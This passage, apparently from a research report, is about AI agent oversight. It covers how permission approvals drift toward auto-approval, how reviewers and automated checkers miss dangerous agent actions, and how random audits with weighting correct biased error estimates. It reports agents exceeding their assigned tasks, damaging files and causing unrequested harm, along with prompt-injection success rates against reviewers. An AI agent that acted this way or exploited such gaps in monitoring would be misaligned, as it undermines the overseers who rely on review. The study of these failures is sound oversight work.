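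Others focus on checking the reviewers. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its official level. To show that approval works, a company would have to report how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted as a test. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, warns in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that people may trust an automated system too much once it has a good track record. IMDA, the agency responsible for the framework, recommends regular audits of human oversight itself.

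*PegasusAI Studio* describes a working system with three levels of autonomy, called "assist", "approve" and "autopilot". Its operators have not yet moved any type of action to autopilot because they are waiting for evidence about which actions succeed without human correction. For every failed computing job, the platform records whether the user asked the AI assistant for help and whether a second attempt finished. It then asks the user whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem, but the operators had not yet collected any answers. This evidence will be useful for failures, but a job that finishes with a wrong result does not create such a record.

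### When the drift stops or reverses

The drift towards auto-approval depends on missing information about how unchecked actions turned out, so it weakens when errors come to light on their own. Turan limits his argument to subjective judgments whose results arrive late. For bank fraud, where the truth usually emerges, he would compare both the guard's and the reviewer's decisions with what happened.

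A modest number of complaints can prevent a complete collapse. Return to the company that counts unchecked refunds as clean and reviews in proportion to its estimate. Suppose a share *s* of the errors in unchecked refunds now comes to light, and the company adds them to its count. The estimate becomes *rp* + (1 − *r*)*sp*, and the share that the company reviews settles at

*r* = *kps* / (1 − *kp*(1 − *s*)).

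With *kp* at 0.8, as before, reviews level off at 17% of refunds if complaints reveal one error in 20, and at 44% if they reveal one in five. Without complaints, reviews would fall to zero. Both levels are below the 80% that the company would review if it counted correctly. Like residents' reports to the police in the urn model, complaints stop the runaway feedback but leave a bias.

Complaints are less useful once the company has stopped reviewing a type. If one error in five comes to light, 1,000 unchecked refunds produce 40 errors and 8 complaints. The apparent error rate is 0.8%, so refunds stay below the 2% threshold. The company would resume reviewing them only if more than half of the errors came to light, or if it knew that it hears about one in five and multiplied the count by five. To learn that fraction, it would have to check some of the refunds nobody complained about.

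A rule that reacts to a single incident, like the Cloud Security Alliance's, is much quicker. If one error in five comes to light, there is a 55% chance of at least one complaint in the first 100 unchecked refunds. If any complaint counted as an incident, refunds would soon be back under review. So would many harmless types of action, since an agent with a 1% error rate would have an 18% chance of a complaint in the same number of actions. Unnecessary review is the safer mistake when a missed error costs 50 times as much as a review.

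People who supervise an agent in real time can also catch errors without approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. A user who turns on automatic approval therefore hasn't necessarily stopped watching. If the company records the interruptions, it gets some labels for auto-approved actions, but only for the mistakes that users noticed.

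Lighter loads can also slow the drift by making the remaining reviews more reliable. Turan uses an AI model to score the risk of 125 actions, and a threshold on that score determines which ones go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability falls to 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that floor at the 65th review.

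When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best threshold sent only 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, full review let 39% through, while the best threshold sent 72% of actions for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Turan stresses that this pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that he did not study real people. The simulation shows that reviewing less can be safer, but not that any particular company has reached the point where it is.

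*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a related argument about software security, that approving many individual actions catches less than checking a sample of them within strict limits. The same could be true in the running example. Reviewers who skim all 1,000 refunds and notice 13.6% of the errors catch between five and six, while those who read 200 chosen at random and notice 80% of the errors in them catch between six and seven, for a fifth of the cost if each review still costs $1. The comparison depends on whether reviewers become that much more careful when they have fewer refunds to read, and whether each careful review takes longer and costs more.

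If a lighter load does make reviewers more careful, ending review of one type of action can keep another type under review. Suppose reviewers overloaded with file changes notice 40% of wrong refunds, so the recorded error rate is 1.6% and the company is about to stop reviewing refunds. It then correctly stops reviewing file changes. If reviewers now notice 60% of wrong refunds, the recorded rate rises to 2.4%, and the company keeps reviewing refunds. But if it had stopped reviewing refunds first, nobody would have been reading them when the reviewers' attention improved. The improvement also has to be large enough. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even the fresh testers were far below the 50% at which reviewing refunds becomes worthwhile.

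A fixed minimum of review is the most dependable of these brakes because the company controls it. Suppose the company always checks 5% of refunds, which is 50 a month, whatever its estimated error rate. An unlucky window can still bring the estimate below 2%, but the next month's 50 checks have an 87% chance of finding at least one error, which would return refunds to full review. The mistake then lasts a little over a month on average instead of indefinitely.

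The minimum costs little compared with the loss it prevents. While refunds wrongly go unchecked, the company loses about $950 a month more than it would by reviewing them. Checking 50 actions a month of a type with a true error rate of 1% costs $50 and prevents about $25 in losses, for a net cost of about $25. But decisions based on only 50 checks would send harmless file changes back to full review in about 40% of months, so the company would do better to combine several months of checks before changing how it reviews a type of action.

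Jarmak uses "approval floor" differently, to mean a list of irreversible actions that will always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record. Her list includes deleting branches of a code repository. PegasusAI Studio has a similar confirmation rule for computing jobs, which applies even to users who have turned off prompts for routine commands. Such a list keeps the most dangerous actions from drifting toward auto-approval, but it supplies no labels for other types of action, whereas reviewing a minimum share of every type does.

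Those checks help only if the company chooses and counts them properly. Reviewers should draw the 50 refunds at random, because suspicious-looking ones aren't typical of the rest. If the database still counts unchecked refunds as clean, the minimum keeps reviews from falling below 5%, but the estimated error rate stays at 5% of 4%, or 0.2%. And if reviewers notice only 13.6% of errors, the company will keep recording an error rate of about half a percent.

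## Measured drift in security rules and coding agents

Computer security has a long public record of people narrowing review policies. A security team can't read every event on its network, so it writes detection rules that search the logs for suspicious patterns and raise alerts for an analyst to check. When a rule raises too many false alarms, someone adds an exclusion that stops the alerts in that situation. An exclusion therefore acts as auto-approval, and analysts record no verdict on the events it covers.

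### Nine years of alert rules

Security staff from many organisations contribute detection rules to SigmaHQ, a public repository. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined 8,234 revisions made to these rules over nine years. One rule raises an alert when someone deletes important scheduled tasks. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus software delete and recreate such tasks, so every upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022, a maintainer added an exclusion to stop those alerts.

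An earlier study of the repository found that half of the changes that maintainers reversed were reversed within 114.5 hours. That figure leaves out changes that nobody reversed. To include those, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared each version of a rule with the next, counting its exclusion conditions, the values listed in them (such as program names), and the conditions that select events. They classified a revision as a narrowing if the number of selecting conditions did not increase and the rule either gained exclusion conditions or kept the same number but listed more values in them. The requirement on selecting conditions keeps the test from misclassifying revisions that extend a rule to new events and add an exclusion to make the extension usable. Comparing only the structure of the rules would have missed the 31% of narrowings that just added a value to an existing list.

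To validate the test, one researcher labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations, and could not decide on 27 of them. Of the 58 detected narrowings that the researcher could judge, 48 were real (83%). The test seems to find about 91% of all narrowings, but that estimate is based on only 35 revisions.

Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for each withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. Exclusions added per rule, net of withdrawals, rose from an average of under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the repository's growth does not explain the accumulation.

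An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. The estimate accounts for exclusions less than three years old. It is probably too low, because the test counts an exclusion as removed whenever the rule's total falls back to its earlier number, even if the maintainer removed a different one. In one rule with 27 exclusions, 24 were still in force, and maintainers had only slightly rewritten the other three.

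### Why adding is easier than removing

An analyst who has just dealt with a false alarm has a reason to add an exclusion, knows what caused the alarm, and can often fix the problem with one line. To remove the exclusion later, someone has to find out what it was for, whether the software still behaves that way, and whether anything now depends on it. Nobody is responsible for this work because no alert prompts it.

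Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that analysts reconsider a rule when it raises an alert, and that an exclusion removes this prompt for the events it covers. That would be lock-in, with a person in place of the fitted estimate. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the timing of exclusion removals. About three-quarters of them came within a year, when somebody probably still remembered the exclusion.

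A rule's importance made no measurable difference to whether its exclusions stayed in place. When a rule was the only one in the repository for a particular attack technique, 63 of 71 exclusions were still in place (89%), compared with 1,093 of 1,268 for other rules (86%). With only 71 cases in the smaller group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

An old exclusion may still be correct. A backup program that was harmless three years ago is probably harmless now. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security centre, where about half of all alerts were correct matches on activity with a legitimate explanation and only 0.01% were real attacks. They studied the text of the rules, not the networks that use them, so they can't tell how many exclusions are wrong. The maintainers also edit the rules by hand, in response to reports from many organisations. The study is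 good evidence that approvals accumulate, but it does not involve a policy that estimates error rates from its own labels.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of these prompts as of August 2026. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish a trend.

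A high approval rate is hard to interpret because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% of actions if 3% were wrong. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual actions, which is part of why Anthropic suspects that many users approve actions by reflex. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most single commands are routine, so some of the gap would exist even if everyone read every prompt.

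Users can also create a rule that approves a type of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a language interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

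These figures resemble the SigmaHQ exclusions, but Anthropic did not publish the number of rules that users deleted, so there is no ratio to compare with 5.4 to 1. The share could also rise just because longer use of the tool gives people more chances to add a rule.

Users' own accounts support the suspicion that they approve permission requests by reflex. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default, while 48% said they read requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most of the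 agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company therefore shouldn't assume that developers who read code closely also read permission requests closely.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

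The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, which is the detection rate used in the refund example. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
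| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better than these testers if they saw only a few difficult cases, rather than a dangerous command among many routine ones.

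The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout a session. Fatigue probably explains part of the fall. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction, since the testers had no project to protect but knew they were being evaluated. The study also did not count false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode does not block everything, according to separate evidence. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, that version blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

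People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than human approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Human approval therefore blocked about 6 points more than automated review, but that difference is too small to mean much in groups of this size.

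The frequency of bad actions may explain much of the difference between the two studies. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and they had only 18 actions to judge. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Ordinary agent work is probably closer to Anthropic's test, so the lower detection rate is the more relevant warning, though it is not a precise estimate for any other job.

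### The companies' case for more automation

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with how people actually review rather than with an ideal reviewer. If the detection rates from the tester study applied to refunds with a 4% error rate, a $1 human review would leave an average loss of $1.73 per refund, while the automated check would leave $0.22 and cost far less to run.

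Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the company's case, but less strongly than the tester study does, because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on what causes a session to be flagged.

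Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier post, writing that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. At the time, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also have selected labels, because they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

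OpenAI makes much the same argument for its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

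Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It correctly refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far, and 99.3% of those in which malicious text instructed the agent to run outside code or leak data. Trębacz and colleagues measured the 99.1% on requests that users had already approved, so it shows how rarely Auto-review blocks what users approve. It doesn't measure safety, because passing a request that a tired user had approved by mistake would count as a success. They therefore tested safety on the artificial cases, since ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions.

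In a newer evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested Auto-review using software versions from July 2026. Malicious instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 5.8% of 720 attempts with Auto-review, compared with 19% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. None succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, but the comparison between the two Codex modes supports OpenAI's claim that an automated reviewer is better than none.

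Both companies also warn that too many prompts lead users to abandon review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that 80 involved users who had switched off approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. The reports show that some users respond to heavy review by ending it, but they cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky switching off approval is.

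### When a checker's verdicts become training data

Once an automated checker makes most of the decisions, people record far fewer verdicts, and the company's error figures may come mainly from the checker. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested what can happen then. A cheap AI model solved school mathematics problems, and a second model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. The system delivered the solutions the checker accepted, replaced the rejected ones with a stronger model's answers, and retrained the cheap model on those replacements. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

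According to the checker, about 3% of the answers delivered in each round were wrong, but the true figure started at 14% and peaked at 32%. Retraining had made the cheap model worse, and none of the figures available inside the system showed it. This was a single training run with models that were small or old by 2026 standards, but the gap is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

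This decline came from retraining the cheap model on a narrow set of hard cases, which eventually broke its output format. Wrongly accepted answers did not cause it, because the model never trained on accepted answers. The run shows that a checker can hide a decline, whatever the cause.

Rajput and colleagues studied training on wrongly accepted answers only in a simulation, with a simple classification task and a checker that approved everything in one region. At the start, 33% of delivered answers were wrong. After eight rounds of retraining on corrections alone, the error rate fell to 25%. When the model also trained on its accepted answers as if they were all correct, the rate fell only to 30%. The researchers had predicted that it might rise, and reported that it didn't. The size of the effect depends on the artificial task, so it is weak evidence about real agents.

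Detection rates can also change when the checker is not retrained. One fixed checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. An agent's improvement can therefore look greater than it is. If the true error rate fell from 4% to 2% while the detection rate fell from 88% to 45%, the recorded error rate would drop from 3.5% to 0.9%. The agent would make half as many errors but appear to make about a quarter as many.

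Better checkers accepted far fewer wrong answers but cost more to use. On harder problems, the strongest checkers accepted 5% to 9% of wrong answers, compared with 42% for the cheap one. One of the strongest rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so the expensive model had to handle nearly half of the work.

### Other explanations for the drift

Convenience alone could produce most of the drift in the field data. A prompt or a false alarm takes up someone's time immediately, while an unchecked error may not affect them until much later, if ever. Maintainers of SigmaHQ used words such as "false positive" or "noisy" in 31% of the narrowing revisions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could match to a message, compared with 3% of unrelated revisions. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver something, he or she would read nothing. People under that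 kind of time pressure would widen their approvals even if they had complete data on past errors.

Greater safety may also justify some of the drift. In the same survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake does less damage, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. If an agent's error rate really has fallen below break-even, less review is the right response. But fatigue can also raise approval rates, so a rising rate alone isn't enough to tell which is the cause.

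A third explanation for the move to auto mode and Auto-review is that, in the companies' tests, the automated checks outperformed the people they replaced. The move also differs from the drift in the refund example because a classifier still examines the riskier actions, so it isn't simply a loss of review.

None of the field data isolates selected labels as the cause of the drift. In SigmaHQ and Claude Code, people widened the approvals by hand. Isolating the effect of selected labels would require comparing two copies of the same policy, one refitted on labels from the cases it chose to check and the other on labels from all cases. The simulation by Rajput and colleagues comes closest to this comparison, since its two loops differ only in whether accepted answers return as labels.

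A permission system that learned from those approvals would be closer to the feedback loop in the refund example. Researchers have already built systems that predict a user's permission decisions from past ones. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect only habit, fatigue or a deadline.

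## How random audits break the loop

The company in the running example can escape lock-in by having a person check randomly chosen actions that its review policy would auto-approve. Each check is a random audit, and the audit rate is the probability that an auto-approved action is audited. The repair has four steps.

1. Give every auto-approved action a known chance of a check, such as 2%. The chance must be above zero.
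2. Record the verdict, along with the chance that the action had of being checked.
3. Weight each verdict by one over that chance. With a 2% audit rate, an audited action counts 50 times. An action that was certain to be reviewed counts once.
4. Refit the review policy to the weighted verdicts.

Write *aᵢ* for the chance that a person checks action *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the action is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated error rate for *N* actions is then

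(1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/*aᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the checked actions. A wrong action enters the sum with probability *aᵢ* and adds 1/*aᵢ* when it does, so on average it adds exactly 1, whether or not the policy considered it risky. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper on sampling with unequal chances.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a month. The company reviews the 1,000 that look riskiest and auto-approves the rest. The table shows the average results of a 2% audit rate, assuming that reviewers catch every error.

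| | Reviewed | Auto-approved | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| **Wrong actions** | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| **Actions checked** | 1,000 | 180 | 1,180 |
| **Errors found** | 40 | 1.8 | 41.8 |
| **Weight of each verdict** | 1 | 50 | |
| **Weighted errors** | 40 | 90 | 130 |

The weighted estimate is 130 errors in 10,000 actions, or 1.3%, which is the true rate. If the company pools its 1,180 verdicts without weights, it gets 41.8 errors in 1,180, or 3.5%. If it counts unchecked actions as clean, it gets 41.8 errors in 10,000, or 0.4%. Without audits, these two methods would have given 4.0% and 0.4%, so adding audits without weighting them leaves most of the bias. Even a 10% audit rate would lower the pooled estimate only to 2.6%.

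Each error that the audits find in a month adds half a percentage point to the weighted estimate. There is a 16% chance that they find none and the estimate comes out at 0.4%, so one month of audits at this rate is not enough for a reliable figure.

If the company applied the 1.3% to every action, it would stop reviewing, because that figure is below the 2% break-even rate, and it would lose $6,500 to 130 errors. If it applied the pooled 3.5%, it would review everything, for $10,000. Its present policy costs $5,500 plus $180 for the audits, and is the cheapest of the three because the reviewed actions have an error rate of 4% and the others 1%. The company needs a separate estimate for each group to see this difference. Every auto-approved action had the same chance of an audit, so the weights cancel out within that group and the estimate is 1.8 in 180. Weights matter when a single estimate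 covers actions with different chances of being checked.

### Refunds after an unlucky window

In an earlier example, refunds left review after 50 in a row happened to be right, although their true error rate is 4%. Without audits, the company's estimate of that rate would stay at zero. The chance that *n* random audits find at least one error is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at *n* = 74. At an audit rate of 2% and 1,000 refunds a month, 74 audits take a little under four months.

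The first error shows that the estimate of zero was wrong, but it may not be enough to bring refunds back under review, because one error in 74 is only 1.4%. Two errors would be 2.7%, and there is an 80% chance of finding at least two. If the company is unlucky again, the audits continue and the estimate keeps moving towards 4%.

### When the weights change the answer

Weights can determine the outcome when one formula covers both checked and unchecked cases. In a lending example by Valdrighi and colleagues, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepted only the smaller of two groups, which made up a tenth of applicants. The model had one parameter, θ, which could not be negative. Raising θ increased the estimate for the accepted group and lowered it for the other group.

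Suppose this lender now accepts 2% of the larger group at random. Out of 1,000 applicants, it sees repayment from 100 in the smaller group and about 18 in the larger one. Without weights, the lender picks the θ that minimises

100 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 18 log(1 + e^θ),

which is lowest when e^θ = 100/18, or θ ≈ 1.7. The model then gives the larger group a 15% chance of repaying, and the lender goes on rejecting them, even though all 18 of those it accepted at random repaid. With a weight of 50, the 18 count as 900. Within the permitted range, the sum is then lowest at θ = 0, where the model gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. That just meets the lender's cutoff, so it accepts everyone.

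But weights are not always necessary. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) study an insurer that learns whether a claim is fraudulent only if it investigates. They prove that the insurer can fit its model as though it had picked claims at random if the model has the right form and the insurer picks claims using only their recorded features and past results. Such a model gives the probability of fraud for a claim with particular features, so how often the insurer investigated claims with those features makes no difference. The lender's model has the wrong form, because no value of θ gives both groups a high chance of repaying.

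A company can't tell from reviewed actions alone whether its model has the right form for unreviewed ones. With random audits, it can fit the model with and without weights. If the fits differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong somewhere, and the company should use the weighted fit or a more flexible model.

Even a correct model needs varied data. In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, an insurer that always investigated the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud could fail to learn the true pattern. An insurer that chose claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probability, appeared to learn it. A claim with a predicted probability of 20% is then 20 times as likely to be investigated as one at 1%, but the 1% claim may still be chosen. The evidence for this rule comes from the simulations, and Revelas and colleagues only conjecture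 the conditions under which it is sure to succeed.

### Discarding records instead

A police department that buys forecasting software may not be able to change how the software weights its records, so Ensign and colleagues correct the records before they enter the software. In their original urn model, each discovered crime added a ball of that area's colour. In the corrected model, each discovery leads to a second draw from the urn, and the new ball goes in only if the second ball drawn is the other colour.

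Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and the urn is 90% red, so the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second draw discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

The proof follows the same reasoning. If the share of red balls is *x* and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the daily chances of adding a ball are

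red: *x* · λ_A · (1 − *x*)

black: (1 − *x*) · λ_B · *x*.

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) appears in both expressions, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the urn contains. As they accumulate, the starting balls matter less, and the urn approaches the correct share. Without the second draw, there would be a feedback loop because the ratio would also depend on *x*.

Discarding records and weighting them are two forms of the same correction. Weighting would multiply A's records by 1/*x* and B's by 1/(1 − *x*). Multiplying both weights by *x*(1 − *x*) gives 1 − *x* and *x*, the shares of A's and B's records that the second draw keeps.

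In simulations with the Oakland data, the corrected urn appeared to settle at the correct shares instead of sending every patrol to Top1, the region with the most drug incidents. It also did so when the simulations included residents' reports, which need different treatment because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues discard only discovered crimes and give full weight to reports from the area that the officer did not visit.

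Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to PredPol's algorithm without changing the algorithm. Its forecasts then fluctuated around the correct shares, but still varied considerably from run to run. The filter removes the bias caused by where officers go, but it doesn't reduce noise or correct for residents reporting only some crimes. They acknowledge that it might fail if recorded crime rates don't match the true rates.

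The method also depends on every area keeping some chance of a visit. If the urn became entirely red, the officer would never go to B and would discover nothing there, while the second draw would always be red and discard every record from A. Both chances in the formula would be zero, so the urn would never change. Weighting would also fail, because there would be no records from B to weight. A very small chance is also a problem in practice. When Ensign and colleagues compared Top1 with a random region, Top1 started with about 99% of the balls, so the second draw initially discarded about 99% of Top1's records.

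The company could use this method on its 10,000 actions by keeping all 180 audits and a random 2% of its 1,000 reviews. The resulting 200 verdicts would contain 2.6 errors on average, which gives the correct error rate of 1.3%. But the company would throw away 980 verdicts it had paid for, so discarding makes sense only if its software can't handle weights.

### Rules that explore by chance

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a rule needs randomness or a good enough threshold would do. It gives the example of a new bank that has applicants' credit scores but doesn't know how likely people with each score are to repay. The bank needs at least 70% of its borrowers to repay. At first it lends only to applicants who score above a cautious cutoff. It then fits a model to the results and uses the model to set its policy.

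In simulations with American credit data, banks with a lenient starting score could end up close to the best policy. Banks that started at 650 or above, on a scale from 300 to 820, learned policies that were almost useless, and collecting more data of the same kind did not help. Those banks had no data on the scores where repayment drops below 70%, so the model had to extrapolate to estimate where that happens.

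Repeated refitting may not free a bank from this trap. Suppose its lending rule starts out stricter than the best one, and call an update exploring if the new rule accepts anyone the old one rejected. Without an exploring update, the bank can never reach the best rule. Kilbertus and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, that the chance of having reached the best rule is at most the sum of each update's chance of being exploring. If that chance is 0.1% per update, the bank has at most about a 10% chance of having reached the best rule after 100 updates. Many standard learning methods change a rule only when it makes mistakes on its training records, so a bank using one of them will keep rejecting the same kinds of applicants if all its borrowers repay.

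In agent review, a company that checks too few types of action is the equivalent of a strict bank. If its updates only remove types from review, it can't get back to the right policy.

An exploring policy gives every kind of case some chance of acceptance. Weighting each accepted case by one over that chance gives an estimate, correct on average, of how well any other policy would have done, even one that nobody has tried. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that exploring policies can come as close as desired to the best policy. Their proof uses a policy that accepts everyone the best policy would accept and accepts everyone else with probability 1/*n*. As *n* grows, the loss from the extra acceptances shrinks towards zero. The best policy can therefore be a simple threshold, even though the bank needs some randomness to find it.

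Audits only need to provide coverage, and Kilbertus and colleagues note that a fixed schedule, such as accepting every *n*th case, would also do this. Random selection is safer for a company because if the agent sends customer messages in batches of 50, checking every 50th message could mean checking the same kind of message each time.

One of their policies is much like a review threshold with audits. It accepts every case above the threshold and accepts cases below it with a probability that falls as the score falls. A company could likewise review every action above its threshold and audit those just below it more often than those that look safest. Each action would then have its own weight, but a rarely audited action would get a very large one, so a single error could move the whole estimate. At an audit rate of 0.1%, one error counts as 1,000.

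Kilbertus and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds of parole decisions using records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. The threshold rule did slightly better at first, but after about 100 rounds the exploring policies had the better average result over the whole period, even counting the losses from exploring. The records came from people whom police and courts had already selected, so the study tests how the rules learn from that dataset, not how they would perform in real parole hearings.

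How long to keep exploring depends on how much future results matter. Wei derives the best policy for a lender facing a single type of applicant with an unknown but constant repayment rate. If the lender values future profits less than present ones, it should start with a lenient threshold and make it stricter as results accumulate, and it may eventually stop accepting applicants for good. It risks being wrong because learning more would cost more than it is worth. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of accepting applicants. A company whose agent changes every few months has a further reason to keep auditing, because the error rate it learned may no longer apply.

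### What it costs to explore

In lending, exploring means making the loan. Suppose a bank earns $1,500 if a borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. An applicant with a 30% chance of default then costs the bank $750 on average, and one with a 50% chance costs $2,250, so learning about the riskiest applicants is the most expensive. In bail decisions, the harm falls on other people, and Kilbertus and colleagues reject fully random decisions there because a court would be releasing defendants by a coin flip.

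Auditing an agent's completed action costs only the reviewer's time and adds no risk, because the action has already gone ahead. In the running example, an audit costs $1 whether the action is right or wrong, though the company may recover part of that if it can still correct an error. If the reviewer checks the action before it takes effect, each audit also prevents an average loss of 50 cents at an error rate of 1% and $2 at a rate of 4%. The more the company has underestimated the error rate for a type of action, the less its audits of that type cost on balance.

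Audits are more expensive when the number of reviewers is fixed, because each audit takes the place of another review. If a reviewer audits an action with a 1% error rate before it takes effect, instead of reviewing a refund with a 4% error rate, the company gives up $1.50, or $270 a month for 180 audits. Tax and customs authorities face this problem because they can inspect only a small share of cases, and every random inspection could have been used on a suspicious case.

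### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has combined targeted and random audits for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by academics and IRS staff, describes the two programmes as they stood then. Operational audits targeted returns that looked likely to understate tax. The National Research Program selected about 15,000 returns a year at random, and auditors examined them almost line by line. Some groups of taxpayers were more likely to be selected than others, so the programme used weights to correct for the difference. The number of random audits had been falling, and the agency was under pressure to cut it further.

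The IRS used the random audits to estimate the gap between the tax that people owed and what they paid, then about $441 billion, and to train the model that helped select returns for operational audits. It did not train that model on the operational audits. Excluding these targeted results breaks the loop without any need to weight them together with the random ones. The disadvantage is that many audits the agency had already paid for did nothing to improve its model.

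Henderson and colleagues tested whether one programme could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the correct result for every return. Each year, a simulated agency could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It picked returns at random for the first two years and then followed one of several methods. In the table, the percentages for the estimate are relative to the true average amount of unpaid tax.

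| Method | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
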